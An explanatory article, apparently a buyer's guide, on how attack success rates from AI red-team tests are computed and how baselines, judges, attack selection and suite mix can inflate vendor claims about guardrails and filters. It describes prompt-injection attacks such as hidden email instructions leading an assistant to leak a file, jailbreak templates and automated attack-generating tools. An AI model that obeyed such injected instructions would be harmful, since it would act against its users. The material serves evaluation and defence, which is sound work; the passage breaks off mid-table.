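# Judging vendor claims of AI security gains from red-team scores

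## How a red-team score is produced

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The testers may be people, programs or other AI models. Most attacks are written messages meant to make a language model produce something its operator forbids or misuse a tool it controls. Companies that sell defences for AI systems use red teaming to show that their products work. They run a set of attacks and publish either the share that succeeded, known as the attack success rate (ASR), or how far that share fell once they switched the product on.

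An invented but typical claim reads: "Our module cuts successful attacks by 90%." Nobody can tell from that sentence alone whether the product is worth buying. A reader would first need to know:

- what system the vendor attacked without the module, and how often attacks on it succeeded;
- which attacks the vendor ran, and whether anyone revised them after seeing the module respond;
- whether the 90% counts single tries or whole objectives, and how many tries each objective got;
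- who or what decided that an attack had succeeded;
- whether the figure measures a fall in successes at all, or only the share of attack messages that the module recognised;
- how much legitimate work the module blocked along the way.

Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, asks nine such questions of the academic literature in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*. It estimates that the choices behind an ASR can change it by 50 percentage points or more for the same attack.

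### The vocabulary

Vendors' claims mostly concern two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user. A public chatbot mainly has to withstand jailbreaks, but an assistant that opens incoming mail is exposed to prompt injection even if all its users are trustworthy.

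A protective module ("the module") is a component added to an AI system to stop attacks. It may be a filter on the model's inputs or outputs, a guardrail model (a second model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe), or a hardened system prompt (standing instructions that warn the model about attacks). The baseline is the same system without the module. Some tools can test both. In Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the tester can run the test on either a bare model or a model combined with guardrails.

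The attack suite ("the suite") is the collection of test attacks. Each attack has a goal, which is a forbidden result such as leaking a given file. An attempt is a single attack input or conversation aimed at a goal, and the tester may make many attempts at the same goal. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they know and how many attempts they can make. A test without a threat model still produces a number, but readers can't tell which attacker it applies to.

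### From one attack to an average

Suppose a firm runs an assistant that reads employees' email and can open files, and the attacker's goal is to get the contents of a confidential file to an outsider. The tester plants a harmless stand-in file containing a unique string of characters, then sends the attack input, an email with hidden instructions, to an employee's inbox. The model reads the email when a user makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the day's mail.

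The model may then ignore the instructions, refuse them openly, or open the file and send its contents out. If a module is present, it may stop the email before the model reads it, or stop the outgoing message. The judge then examines the record. A simple rule is enough in this case: the label is 1 if the string left the firm and 0 if it didn't.

Most goals are harder to check. A response that gives harmful advice, for example, contains no unique string to search for. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fujitsu's European research arm, describes two types of automated judge: rules that look for keywords or patterns, and language models that read the response, sometimes against a written rubric. Changing the judge can change the score even when the attacks and responses stay the same. Some judges give a grade instead of a yes or no, and a threshold then turns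 the grade into a label. In the testing kit of Strands Agents, a toolkit for AI agents, the default threshold is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack that obtained only a partial leak counts as a success. A tester who wants to count only substantial breaches has to raise the threshold to 0.7.

The score is the average of the labels. In the form that Erez and colleagues give,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i)$$

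where $x_i$ is the attack input of attempt $i$, $y_i$ is the system's response, $J$ is the judge's label (0 or 1) and $N$ is the number of attempts.

If the vendor makes 200 attempts, ten at each of 20 goals, and 140 succeed without the module, the ASR is 70% per attempt. If 14 succeed with the module, the ASR falls to 7%, which is the advertised cut of 90%.

The same labels also yield an ASR per goal, which can be very different from the ASR per attempt. A goal counts as lost if any of its ten attempts succeeded. If the 14 remaining successes fall on 14 different goals, the protected system loses 14 of 20 goals, or 70%. If the 140 baseline successes all fell on those same 14 goals, ten on each, the baseline also loses 70%. The module has then cut the ASR per attempt by 90% but left the ASR per goal unchanged. This is the extreme case, but it matters to anyone whose attackers can try again.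 Published figures are often per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, calls the term "attack success rate" misleading because in jailbreak studies it usually reports the share of goals met, and researchers differ in how they get from attempts to goals.

### What the scanners automate

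Hardly anyone runs hundreds of attempts by hand. Three open-source tools recur in vendors' and researchers' reports: garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo.

NVIDIA's garak is a vulnerability scanner (Aracan, 2026, *Red team your AI model with garak*) whose parts closely follow the steps above. A "probe" supplies the attack inputs, a "generator" passes them to the target and collects its output, a "detector" looks for one type of failure, and an "evaluator" converts the detector's findings into pass and fail results (garak, *Key Concepts and Classes*). With Microsoft's PyRIT, the tester chooses a target and a "scenario", which bundles attack strategies, datasets and scoring (Microsoft, *PyRIT Scanner*). PyRIT can run single messages or whole conversations, and it also has an interface for human testers (Microsoft, *PyRIT*). With Promptfoo, the tester describes what the system is for, "plugins" generate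 attack inputs guided by that description, and "strategies" deliver them (Promptfoo, *Red team Configuration*).

The tools supply attacks, send them, label the responses and add up the labels. The tester still has to define the threat model and judge whether a ready-made suite resembles the attacks that a given system will meet. Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. It explains that a higher pass rate is better, but that scores from different probes are not on a common scale. It also says that each run leaves a log with every prompt, every response and the score each response received. A buyer can ask a vendor for that log and recount the results.

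### Defence rates, detection rates and risk scores

Vendors often publish a figure other than the ASR. The simplest is a defence rate, which is 1 minus the ASR. In the invented test, it rises from 30% to 93%. The pass rate in garak is also a defence rate, so a "failed" attempt in its reports means that the attack succeeded.

A detection rate differs from the ASR because it is the share of attack inputs that the module flags, whether or not they would have succeeded. Suppose 20 of 200 attempts succeed against a fairly robust baseline, and the vendor adds a module that flags and blocks 180 of the 200 inputs, a detection rate of 90%. The ASR falls to zero if the model would have refused the 20 missed inputs anyway, but stays at 10% if those are the 20 that succeed. The second case is plausible, because a subtle attack may get past the module for the same reason that it gets past the model. A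 buyer can therefore learn little about successful attacks from a detection rate unless the vendor also reports what happened to the inputs that the module missed.

Some detection scores also count errors on harmless messages. HiveTrace's *Methodology* for a leaderboard of guardrails scores each guardrail on each dataset by taking the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content it catches and the share of safe content it lets through. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guardrail can't earn a high score by blocking everything. This is a sensible design for a classifier, but the score doesn't measure whether any attack reached its goal.

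Weighted risk scores move further from the raw count. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* gives each vulnerability between 0 and 10 points, adding up severity, ease of exploitation and how readily a person could carry out the attack. Any success adds 1.5 points, plus 2.5 times the ASR. In one worked example, data theft by prompt injection with an ASR of 70% scores 7.19. With an ASR of 7%, the same formulas give about 5.49, so a 90% cut in successful attacks lowers the risk score by only 24%. The flat 1.5 points are defensible, because an attacker who succeeds 7% of the time can still get in. But they also mean that a suite too small to turn up a rare success produces a score more than 1.5 points lower than a suite that finds one.

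The rules for counting can matter as much as the weights. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports*, the manual for a commercial red-teaming product, describes a risk score from 0 to 100. For attacks from the product's own library, the score depends on the number and severity of successful attacks. The product runs each of these attacks several times and counts it once, however often it succeeds. It computes the ASR only from attacks that got a valid response, so requests that ended in an error are left out. This is reasonable when the target was briefly offline, but it could mislead if a module blocks attacks by returning an error and the scanner records them as errors. In the invented test, if 126 of the 200 attempts were blocked that way, the 14 successes would be 19% of the remaining 74 attempts instead of 7% of 200, and the module would look worse than it is. Users can also overrule the judge and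 recalculate the scores. The exported report shows both the original and corrected verdicts, which makes it more useful to a buyer than the headline score.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how to reduce a whole run to one score between 1.0 and 5.0, with the more important probes weighted two to one. The developers warn that relying on this score instead of the full report is "a security risk - without exceptions". They allow comparisons only between runs that use the same version and configuration of garak, and they expect the same target to score worse under newer versions. If a vendor tested the baseline with last year's release and the module with this year's, the two scores can't be compared.

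### Finding flaws and measuring rates

Red teaming began mostly as a search for any way in. A single success was worth reporting because it proved that a flaw existed and gave the developers something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism, since it involves no claim about rates. In this kind of search, it is fine, even desirable, for testers to follow hunches and concentrate on whatever seems to be working.

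The same freedom makes a success rate unreliable. On the same system, a tester who finds an opening and tries thirty variations on it will record a higher share of successes than one who moves on after the first. Neither rate can be generalized to attacks outside the exercise. Finding nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, therefore recommends using unstructured red teaming to discover new test items, and writing a specification before measuring with them. The specification it recommends covers the categories of attack, the minimum number of items in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring criteria.

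Automated tools blur the line between search and measurement, because a search now also produces statistics. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an example from the security firm Dreadnode. An AI agent took one operator's plain-language instructions, ran 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and reached an ASR of 85%. The article doesn't make clear whether that means roughly 58 of the goals or 573 of the attacks. The same model served as attacker and judge. The result is convincing evidence that Llama Scout has many weaknesses and that finding them now takes little effort, but it would make a poor baseline for a product claim. If a vendor showed that its module stops 90% of the successful attacks from such a run, the figure would cover only known attacks, and future ones may look quite different.

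### What makes two scores comparable

Any claim of improvement compares two ASRs, one with the module and one without. Chouldechova and colleagues explain what such a comparison requires with an analogy to a clinical trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one and follow them for three years. In the example, 40% of patients survive on the standard treatment and 65% on the new one. Saying that more patients survived on the new treatment simply describes the patients in the study. Saying that it would help other patients is an inference from the sample to a population, and requires at least a test of statistical significance. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure and on the treatment's side effects and costs.

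The vendor's 90% describes only 200 attempts, but the buyer wants to know about attacks that nobody has sent yet. The ASR is an estimate of the true success rate, which is the share of attacks in the population of interest that actually meet the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two such estimates.

They call one of them conceptual coherence, meaning that the two quantities being estimated must be comparable. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, no sample would be large enough to make the conclusion valid. They found the same problem in well-cited jailbreak research, where one ASR was the share of goals reached in a single attempt and the other was the share reached in any of several hundred attempts.

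The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must be a sound measurement of the quantity it stands for. This requires an exact threat model that specifies a criterion of success, a distribution of goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The actual test uses a judge to approximate the criterion and a suite of test cases to approximate the distribution, and either approximation can be poor. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, since it reflects chance variation and not systematic error. A precise definition of success isn't enough either. If an attack counted as successful whenever the response contained the word "hibiscus", every judge would agree on every label, but the ASR would have nothing to do with safety.

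Running the same suite with and without the module goes a long way towards meeting the first condition, provided that the number of attempts per goal is also the same. It doesn't guarantee the second. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in the training data of a system's next version. The procedure is identical both times, but the second result no longer measures what the first one did. The same problem arises when a vendor has tuned its module on the suite. The judge may also handle a module's block notice less reliably than a refusal in the model's own words. Stanford AIMS Lab's definition of a valid comparison accordingly requires equal judge error rates on both sides.

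The two runs can use different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a fair study of toxic speech in Canada would use different test material in English and in French but the same definition of toxic speech. By the same reasoning, a tester may revise the attacks after seeing how the module responds, as a real attacker would, and still compare the result with the baseline, as long as the attacker has the same goals, means and freedom to revise against both systems.

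## The baseline and the kind of percentage

Even when the suite, judge and number of attempts are the same for both systems, the vendor's choice of baseline and of how to express the difference can make a modest improvement look impressive.

### One result, several percentages

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that already has a filter on incoming messages and a system prompt that warns about attacks. A vendor offers to add a security module. A tester sends 1,000 attacks, one attempt each, to the bare model without the filter or prompt, and 600 succeed. Against the deployed assistant, 100 succeed. With the module added, 60 succeed.

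If $A_0$ is the ASR per attempt on the baseline and $A_1$ is the ASR with the module, vendors usually state the gain in one of these forms:

$$\text{point change} = A_0 - A_1 \qquad \text{relative reduction} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} \qquad \text{times fewer} = \frac{A_0}{A_1}$$

| Baseline | ASR per attempt | Percentage points | Relative reduction | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 60% → 6% | 54 | 90% | 10 |
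| Deployed product | 10% → 6% | 4 | 40% | 1.7 |

The vendor can advertise a 90% reduction with correct arithmetic, but the bank would see a 40% reduction, because the bank's own safeguards had already stopped 500 of the 540 attacks the vendor counts as stopped.

The bank's defence rate rose from 90% to 94%. Dividing those 4 points by the old defence rate gives an improvement of 4.4%, while dividing them by the 10% of attacks that used to succeed gives 40%. A buyer comparing one vendor's "4%" with another's "40%" may be looking at identical results.

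"Times fewer" contains the same information as the relative reduction but grows much faster as the reduction approaches 100%. A 90% reduction means 10 times fewer successes, 99% means 100 times fewer, and 99.9% means 1,000 times fewer. If only ten attacks beat the baseline, going from one success to two with the module changes "10 times fewer" to "5 times fewer", and if none succeed with the module, the ratio is undefined.

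Percentage points are the most direct way to estimate what a purchase would achieve. If the bank receives 1,000 attacks a year like those in the suite, a 4-point drop means 40 fewer successful attacks. With 25 attacks a year, it means one fewer. The relative reduction is more useful for judging how much of the remaining problem the module removes, but it is measured against a particular baseline and may not hold for another. If a vendor publishes the raw counts for both systems, the buyer can calculate every other figure.

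### Flagged attacks and stopped attacks

The vendor might not mention the deployed product at all, and report only that the module flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks. That is a detection rate of 90%, and it is compatible with the modest result above:

| | Would have failed anyway | Would have succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module flags | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Module misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

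The module's added protection is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops, which is 40 of 100. If every flag leads to a block, then

$$A_1 = A_0 \,(1 - d_s)$$

where $d_s$ is the detection rate among the attacks that would have succeeded. The relative reduction therefore equals $d_s$, whatever the detection rate over all 1,000 attacks.

When the baseline is weak, the detection rate implies a minimum reduction in successful attacks. If 600 of 1,000 attacks would succeed on the bare model and the module misses 100 of the 1,000, it must stop at least 500 of the 600, or 83%. That minimum shrinks as the baseline improves, and it disappears once the baseline's ASR is no higher than the module's miss rate. So the detection rate is least informative for buyers who already have decent protection.

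Some filters aren't designed to separate dangerous attacks from hopeless ones. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, a small classifier, defines a malicious prompt as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is likely to work. This is reasonable for monitoring, since a failed attack can still reveal a persistent attacker.

Whether dangerous attacks are harder or easier to detect than the rest is an empirical question. Meta argued in the model card for *Prompt Guard 86M*, the filter's first version, that elaborate prompts capable of defeating a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. If so, $d_s$ would be higher than the overall detection rate. This is plausible for well-known jailbreak scripts with distinctive phrasing, but less so for an injected instruction in ordinary business English.

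The newer filter's published scores vary widely. On a private set of English jailbreaks, it detected 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while reading data that contains prompt injections, Meta's card gives an attack prevention rate of 81.2%, at a setting strict enough to cause a 3% loss of utility. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter reduced the ASR on the same benchmark by 57%, with a 1.5% loss of utility. The stricter setting probably accounts for much of the gap between 57% and 81%. The 97.5% is a detection rate on different attacks, so it doesn't predict either AgentDojo result.

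### Baselines that flatter

The easiest way to get a weak baseline is to switch off the existing safeguards. This can be reasonable when the goal is to compare the models themselves. Cisco, the networking company, tests base models without guardrails or other safety layers for this reason, and acknowledges that production systems often include them. But a bare model's score is misleading as the "before" figure for a customer who would never deploy the bare model.

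A vendor might instead test the bare model with only its own module added. This keeps the bank's filter from contributing to the result, but the module still gets credit for stopping attacks that the filter would have stopped, so the bank can't expect the same gain.

Leaving the system prompt out of the baseline is harder to notice. A deployed assistant nearly always has one, and adding a few defensive sentences to it takes little effort. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, teaching a model to rank some instructions above others, most commonly through a system prompt, improves robustness by less than 50%. That gain is too small to rely on but large enough to change a comparison. If the product is a hardened system prompt, the baseline should contain the customer's ordinary prompt.

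How much a better baseline changes the claim depends on how many attacks still succeed with the module. Keep the final count at 60 and let the baseline improve:

| Successes on the baseline | Successes with the module | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 90% |
| 400 | 60 | 85% |
| 200 | 60 | 70% |
| 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 60 | 60 | 0% |

Suppose 60 attacks still succeed with the vendor's product in place. If other safeguards lower the baseline from 600 successful attacks to 400, the advertised reduction falls only from 90% to 85%. If they lower it from 100 to 60, the reduction falls from 40% to zero. A vendor's assurance that the baseline "included standard safeguards" is therefore of little use without the number of attacks that succeeded against it.

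The choice of model matters for the same reason. *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, by the Swiss AI evaluation company LatticeFlow AI, describes a test of Apertus, an open model developed by Swiss public institutions. The model rejected up to 21.2% of attacks on its own and up to 99% with guardrails. LatticeFlow points out that the developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data but, unlike commercial providers, didn't explicitly train the model for safety and security. The bare model is the right baseline for a firm that plans to deploy Apertus, but a firm using a model with extensive safety training shouldn't expect a gain of 78 points, because fewer attacks would succeed on its model even without guardrails.

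### Taking apart Meta's LlamaFirewall claim

LlamaFirewall is a free framework that places several modules around an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. One module, PromptGuard 2, is the small filter already described, which looks for explicit attack phrasing in incoming text. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a larger language model to judge whether the agent's latest action still serves the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues, who built the framework at Meta, report that the two modules together reduced the ASR by more than 90%.

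Their baseline is labelled "No Guardrail". For this test, they applied the modules to public recordings of ten models working through AgentDojo's 97 tasks, once without attacks and once under attack, and didn't run any agents themselves. The ASR here is the share of recorded attack runs that succeeded, and benign utility is the share of tasks completed in the runs without attacks.

| | No guardrail | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
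|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 17.63% | 7.53% | 2.89% | 1.75% |
| Relative reduction in ASR | – | 57% | 84% | 90% |
| Benign utility | 47.73% | 47.01% | 43.09% | 42.68% |

The advertised 90% is a relative reduction in successful attacks. The defence rate rises by 15.9 percentage points, from about 82% to about 98%. For utility, the paper gives the new level, 42.7%, and calls the drop modest. In relative terms, the system completes 10.6% fewer tasks. Many buyers would accept that trade-off, but they need both changes on the same scale to judge it.

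The attack runs are recorded and their outcomes are already fixed, so the relative reduction is exactly the share of successful attacks that the modules flagged, $d_s$. This makes it much better evidence of added protection than an ordinary detection rate. The same paper also reports that AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of attempts to hijack an agent's goal on an in-house benchmark, at a false positive rate of 2.5%. That figure is close to the 84% in the table, but it is a detection rate from a different suite.

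The recordings also make the scoring rather generous. Chennabasappa and colleagues reclassified a run as defended if a module flagged a successful attack at any point, so a flag raised after the agent had leaked the data would count as prevention. AlignmentCheck is meant to examine each action as the agent proposes it, so many flags would presumably come in time in a live system, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many. A recording also can't show what an agent would have done after a block, such as trying another route to the same harmful action.

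The baseline is also dated. The recordings come from models that were current in 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Their age could make the gain look larger or smaller than it would be on a newer model. These agents completed fewer than half of their tasks even when nobody attacked them, and an agent that struggles with its user's task may also fail at the attacker's. A newer model might resist more injections but carry out the attacker's task more competently when one succeeds. The pooled result for ten old models doesn't show which effect would be larger on the one model a buyer uses.

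All the attack runs used a single attack template, and the developers warn that AgentDojo covers mainly a narrow class of attacks (the next section discusses the choice of attacks). So the claim is decent evidence that the two modules together catch most successful injections of one well-known type, on agents with no other defence. A company whose agent already has a filter should expect a different number, probably a smaller one.

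### When a strong baseline hides a useful module

The same table also gives a reason not to always demand the strongest possible baseline. PromptGuard 2 lowers the ASR by 10.1 points when added to an undefended agent, but by only 1.1 points, from 2.89% to 1.75%, when the agent already has AlignmentCheck. The second drop is smaller because AlignmentCheck leaves few attacks for the filter to stop.

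The filter's benefit shrinks much less in relative terms, since it still removes 39% of the successful attacks that AlignmentCheck misses. If the two modules missed successful attacks independently, about 1.2% of attack runs would have got past both. The actual figure of 1.75% suggests that the modules share some weaknesses but are far from duplicates.

A typical test could easily miss this. In a suite of 200 attacks, an ASR of 2.89% means about six successes, and the filter would reduce them to three or four. That difference could be luck, and a buyer might conclude that the filter adds nothing. To see its effect, the tester needs either far more attacks or attacks that are better at beating the existing defences.

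The filter may also be useful in ways that the suite doesn't test. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could aim an injection at AlignmentCheck itself, and they list scanning its inputs with PromptGuard as one protection. A suite without attacks on the checker doesn't measure this benefit. The filter would also matter more if the company later dropped AlignmentCheck because it was too slow or expensive. A strong baseline is right for deciding what to add to a system today, but it doesn't measure how much a module would contribute if something else failed.

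### LatticeFlow's stronger baseline

Unlike the bare-model test, LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) uses a baseline model that already has defensive instructions. Its attacks come from TensorTrust, a collection written by people. The model receives instructions to grant access only to someone who enters a secret code, then the attacker's message, then closing defensive instructions. LatticeFlow tried several arrangements of these messages and used the one with the highest defence rate, to find out how safe the system could be without a guardrail. The guardrail therefore gets no credit for attacks that a well-arranged prompt could have stopped.

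The "after" score is less satisfactory. To calculate it, LatticeFlow removes the defensive instructions, shows the guardrail only the attackers' messages, and counts how many it flags. An attack that appeared against several defences in the baseline test now counts once. The "after" score is therefore a detection rate for the guardrail alone, while the "before" score is a defence rate for a whole system. LatticeFlow explains that a guardrail could mistake the defensive instructions for an attack. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the guardrail, but the company could still have passed the unflagged attacks on to the defended model.

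The method understates the guardrail's benefit in one respect, because some of the attacks the guardrail misses would fail against the model anyway. This hardly matters when the guardrail flags 99% of attacks, but it would matter a great deal in the bank's case. The deployed product's defence rate and the module's detection rate are both 90%, so LatticeFlow's calculation would show no improvement, even though the module stops 40 of the 100 attacks that used to succeed.

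A strong baseline can also get lost on the way to the headline. LatticeFlow AI's *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows*, a press release about five open models, announces that security scores "jumped from 1.8% to 99.6%". No single model made that jump:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.8% | 98.6% | 96.8 |
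| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 99.4% | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 51.8% | 99.4% | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 99.6% | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 99.4% | 38.1 |

The 1.8% is the lowest score before guardrails, and the 99.6% is a different model's score, the highest after guardrails. The scores after guardrails are all within one point of each other, as expected if they depend mainly on the guardrail. Nearly all the variation in the gains, which range from 38 to 97 points, therefore comes from the baselines.

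The baselines are not very stable. In the methodology document, LatticeFlow gives Qwen3-32B a score of about 25% before guardrails, less than half the 56.3% in the press release. A different set of attacks or a change of procedure could explain the discrepancy. The gain for this model is about 74 points with the lower baseline and 43 with the higher one. The release also describes the baseline as the model "as typically used out-of-the-box", which suggests that LatticeFlow didn't look for the best-defended setup.

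### Attacks chosen because they once worked

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This matters when too few attacks beat a strong baseline, because a tester may then be tempted to build the suite from attacks that have beaten it before. Red teams naturally save the attacks that worked, and testing the others can seem wasteful.

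Suppose that each of 400 candidate attacks succeeds half the time. The tester tries each one once against the baseline and keeps the 200 or so that succeed, so the baseline's recorded ASR on this suite is 100%. If the tester runs the suite again without changing anything, about 100 attacks succeed. If someone had installed an ineffective module between the two runs, it would appear to have cut the ASR by 50%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

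Real attacks differ in how reliable they are. If attack $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, it has a probability of $p_i$ of entering the suite and the same probability of succeeding again, so

$$\text{expected ASR on the rerun} = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If a red team tries 200 attacks that work 90% of the time and 800 that work 10% of the time, and keeps only those that succeed, its suite will contain about 180 of the reliable attacks and 80 of the unreliable ones. On a rerun against the same unchanged system, about 162 of the reliable attacks and 8 of the unreliable ones will succeed, or 170 out of 260. The ASR is then 65%, an apparent reduction of 35%.

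The effect grows if the tester makes many attempts before deciding which attacks to keep. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so nearly all such attacks would enter the suite. If the tester then tries each one once more, about 10% succeed, which looks like a 90% reduction even though no module was used.

Experiments suggest that such unreliable attacks are common. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the Llama 2 7B Chat model without any jailbreak technique. They sampled 50 responses to each request, using a setting that made the model's word choice highly random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one response per request. The judges and settings weren't identical, so repetition isn't the only cause of the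 gap. Still, anyone who saved the successful requests as a suite of proven attacks would probably see many of them fail on the next attempt.

Comparisons between two products have the same problem. If a vendor collects attacks that beat a competitor's filter and then runs them once against its own, the competitor starts with a recorded ASR of 100%. The vendor's filter could be exactly as good as the competitor's and still record a much lower ASR.

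The tester can correct this by rerunning the baseline on the finished suite, at the same time as the system with the module, and discarding the results used to select the attacks. If 100 of the 200 saved attacks succeed on the new baseline run and 40 succeed with the module, the reduction is 60%, compared with 80% against the old results. The 60% still applies only to the kind of attacks that tend to beat this baseline. Meta avoided the false reduction by replaying recordings instead. Its modules examined the same runs in which the attacks had succeeded, so no attack could fail simply because it was run again.

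## Which attacks are in the suite

The result applies only to the attacks in the suite, however carefully a tester reruns the baseline. Few modules work equally well against every kind of attack, and a suite's ASR is an average over the kinds it contains. Whoever decides how many attacks of each kind to include therefore strongly influences the headline result.

### How the mix sets the percentage

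Suppose a module works very well against known templates, which are widely copied attack texts with a slot for the attacker's goal, but poorly against unfamiliar injections. It lowers the ASR per attempt from 80% to 5% on templates, and from 40% to 36% on unfamiliar injections. If templates make up a share $w$ of the suite, then

$$A_0 = 0.80w + 0.40(1-w) \qquad A_1 = 0.05w + 0.36(1-w)$$

| Templates in the suite | ASR without the module | ASR with the module | Relative reduction |
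|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 8.1% | 89% |
| 50% | 60% | 20.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 44% | 32.9% | 25% |

The module is the same in every row. A vendor whose suite consists mostly of templates can advertise an 89% reduction, but a buyer who faces mostly unfamiliar injections will get a 25% reduction.

Templates affect the relative reduction more than their number suggests, because each kind of attack counts in proportion to its successes on the baseline, and templates succeed twice as often as the other attacks. In the evenly split suite, they supply two thirds of the successful attacks, so the overall reduction is 66%, closer to the module's 94% on templates than to its 10% on the rest. A high baseline ASR therefore doesn't show that a suite is demanding. The 76% in the top row is high because old attacks work well on an undefended model.

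The mix also has to stay fixed between the two runs. If a tester ran the template-heavy suite first and the injection-heavy suite later on the same system, with no module installed in either run, the ASR would fall from 76% to 44%, a 42% relative reduction.

Real filters can be just as uneven. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran five published injection attacks against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each attack made one attempt at each of 420 tasks, and the table gives the share that succeeded with no module and with each of two filters:

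| Attack | No module | PromptGuard | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 25.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| InjecAgent | 25.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| ImportantMsgs | 27.4% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| ToolKnow | 41.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| ChatInject | 46.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Average | 33.3% | 10.3% | 3.3% |

PromptGuard cuts successful attacks by 69% on average across the five attacks. The cut would be more than 99% in a suite of only IgnorePrev, InjecAgent and ChatInject, and 26% in a suite of the other two. PromptGuard beats PIGuard on each of the first three attacks and loses badly on the other two, so either vendor could come out ahead by choosing which attacks to include, without falsifying anything.

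There is no neutral set of weights. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people who assemble test sets rarely calibrate difficulty across categories, so a model may face a novice test in one category and a graduate-level test in another. They suggest that a comparison between categories has a clear meaning if the prompts follow the distribution of harmful requests in actual use. By the same reasoning, an overall average would then describe how often the system misbehaves in practice.

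Weights from past traffic are less helpful against an attacker who picks the attack most likely to work. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, argue that robustness depends on the worst case, because one working technique is enough to break a system. In the invented example, a well-informed attacker would use templates before the module is added, succeeding 80% of the time, and unfamiliar injections afterwards, succeeding 36% of the time. The attacker's best option is therefore 55% less effective, regardless of the mix of attacks in the suite. This figure assumes that attackers know what works, and many won't.

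A buyer can avoid most of the problem by asking for separate results for each kind of attack. With the invented figures and a guess that 30% of incoming attacks will be templates, the ASR would fall from 52% to 26.7%, a reduction of 49%. The guess may be wrong, but the buyer chose it and can easily change it.

### Near-duplicates

A suite can contain thousands of attacks that hardly differ from one another. Suppose that 100 distinct attacks beat the baseline and the module stops 50 of them. The tester then adds 400 rewordings of one attack that the module stops, and the module stops those too. The score rises from 50% to 90% (450 of 500). If the 400 are instead rewordings of an attack that the module misses, and it misses them all, the score falls to 10%. Rewordings aren't independent tests, so the extra 400 add little information about the module and make either score look more precise than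 it is.

Automated attack tools readily produce this kind of repetition. A tool that earns a reward for each success tends to find a trick that works and reuse it on the next task. Its developers can add a reward for variety, but the usual measures of variety compare wording, which is easy to change without changing the trick. RL-Hammer's developers, for example, found that their tool satisfied such a measure by altering capital letters and adding irrelevant text (cited in He et al.). For the same reason, a vendor can't remove all near-duplicates by searching the suite for similar sentences.

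To find out whether more successful attacks make a better collection, He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, another tool that trains a language model to write injections. They ran each tool against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

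The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on PISmith's collection and another on RL-Hammer's smaller one. They attacked both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark from the one used for practice, with one fixed attack and two search programs that revised their injections for up to about 250 attempts per task. For each task, they reported the highest of the three success rates. The worst-case rate was 47.5% for the copy retrained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% for the copy retrained on RL-Hammer's.

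The researchers repeated the comparison on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second way of retraining. They also tested PIPETTE, their own system, which gives its attack tool an extra reward for successes that use a new strategy. Each cell below gives the number of the 40 tasks lost to the most successful attack:

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
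|---|---|---|---|
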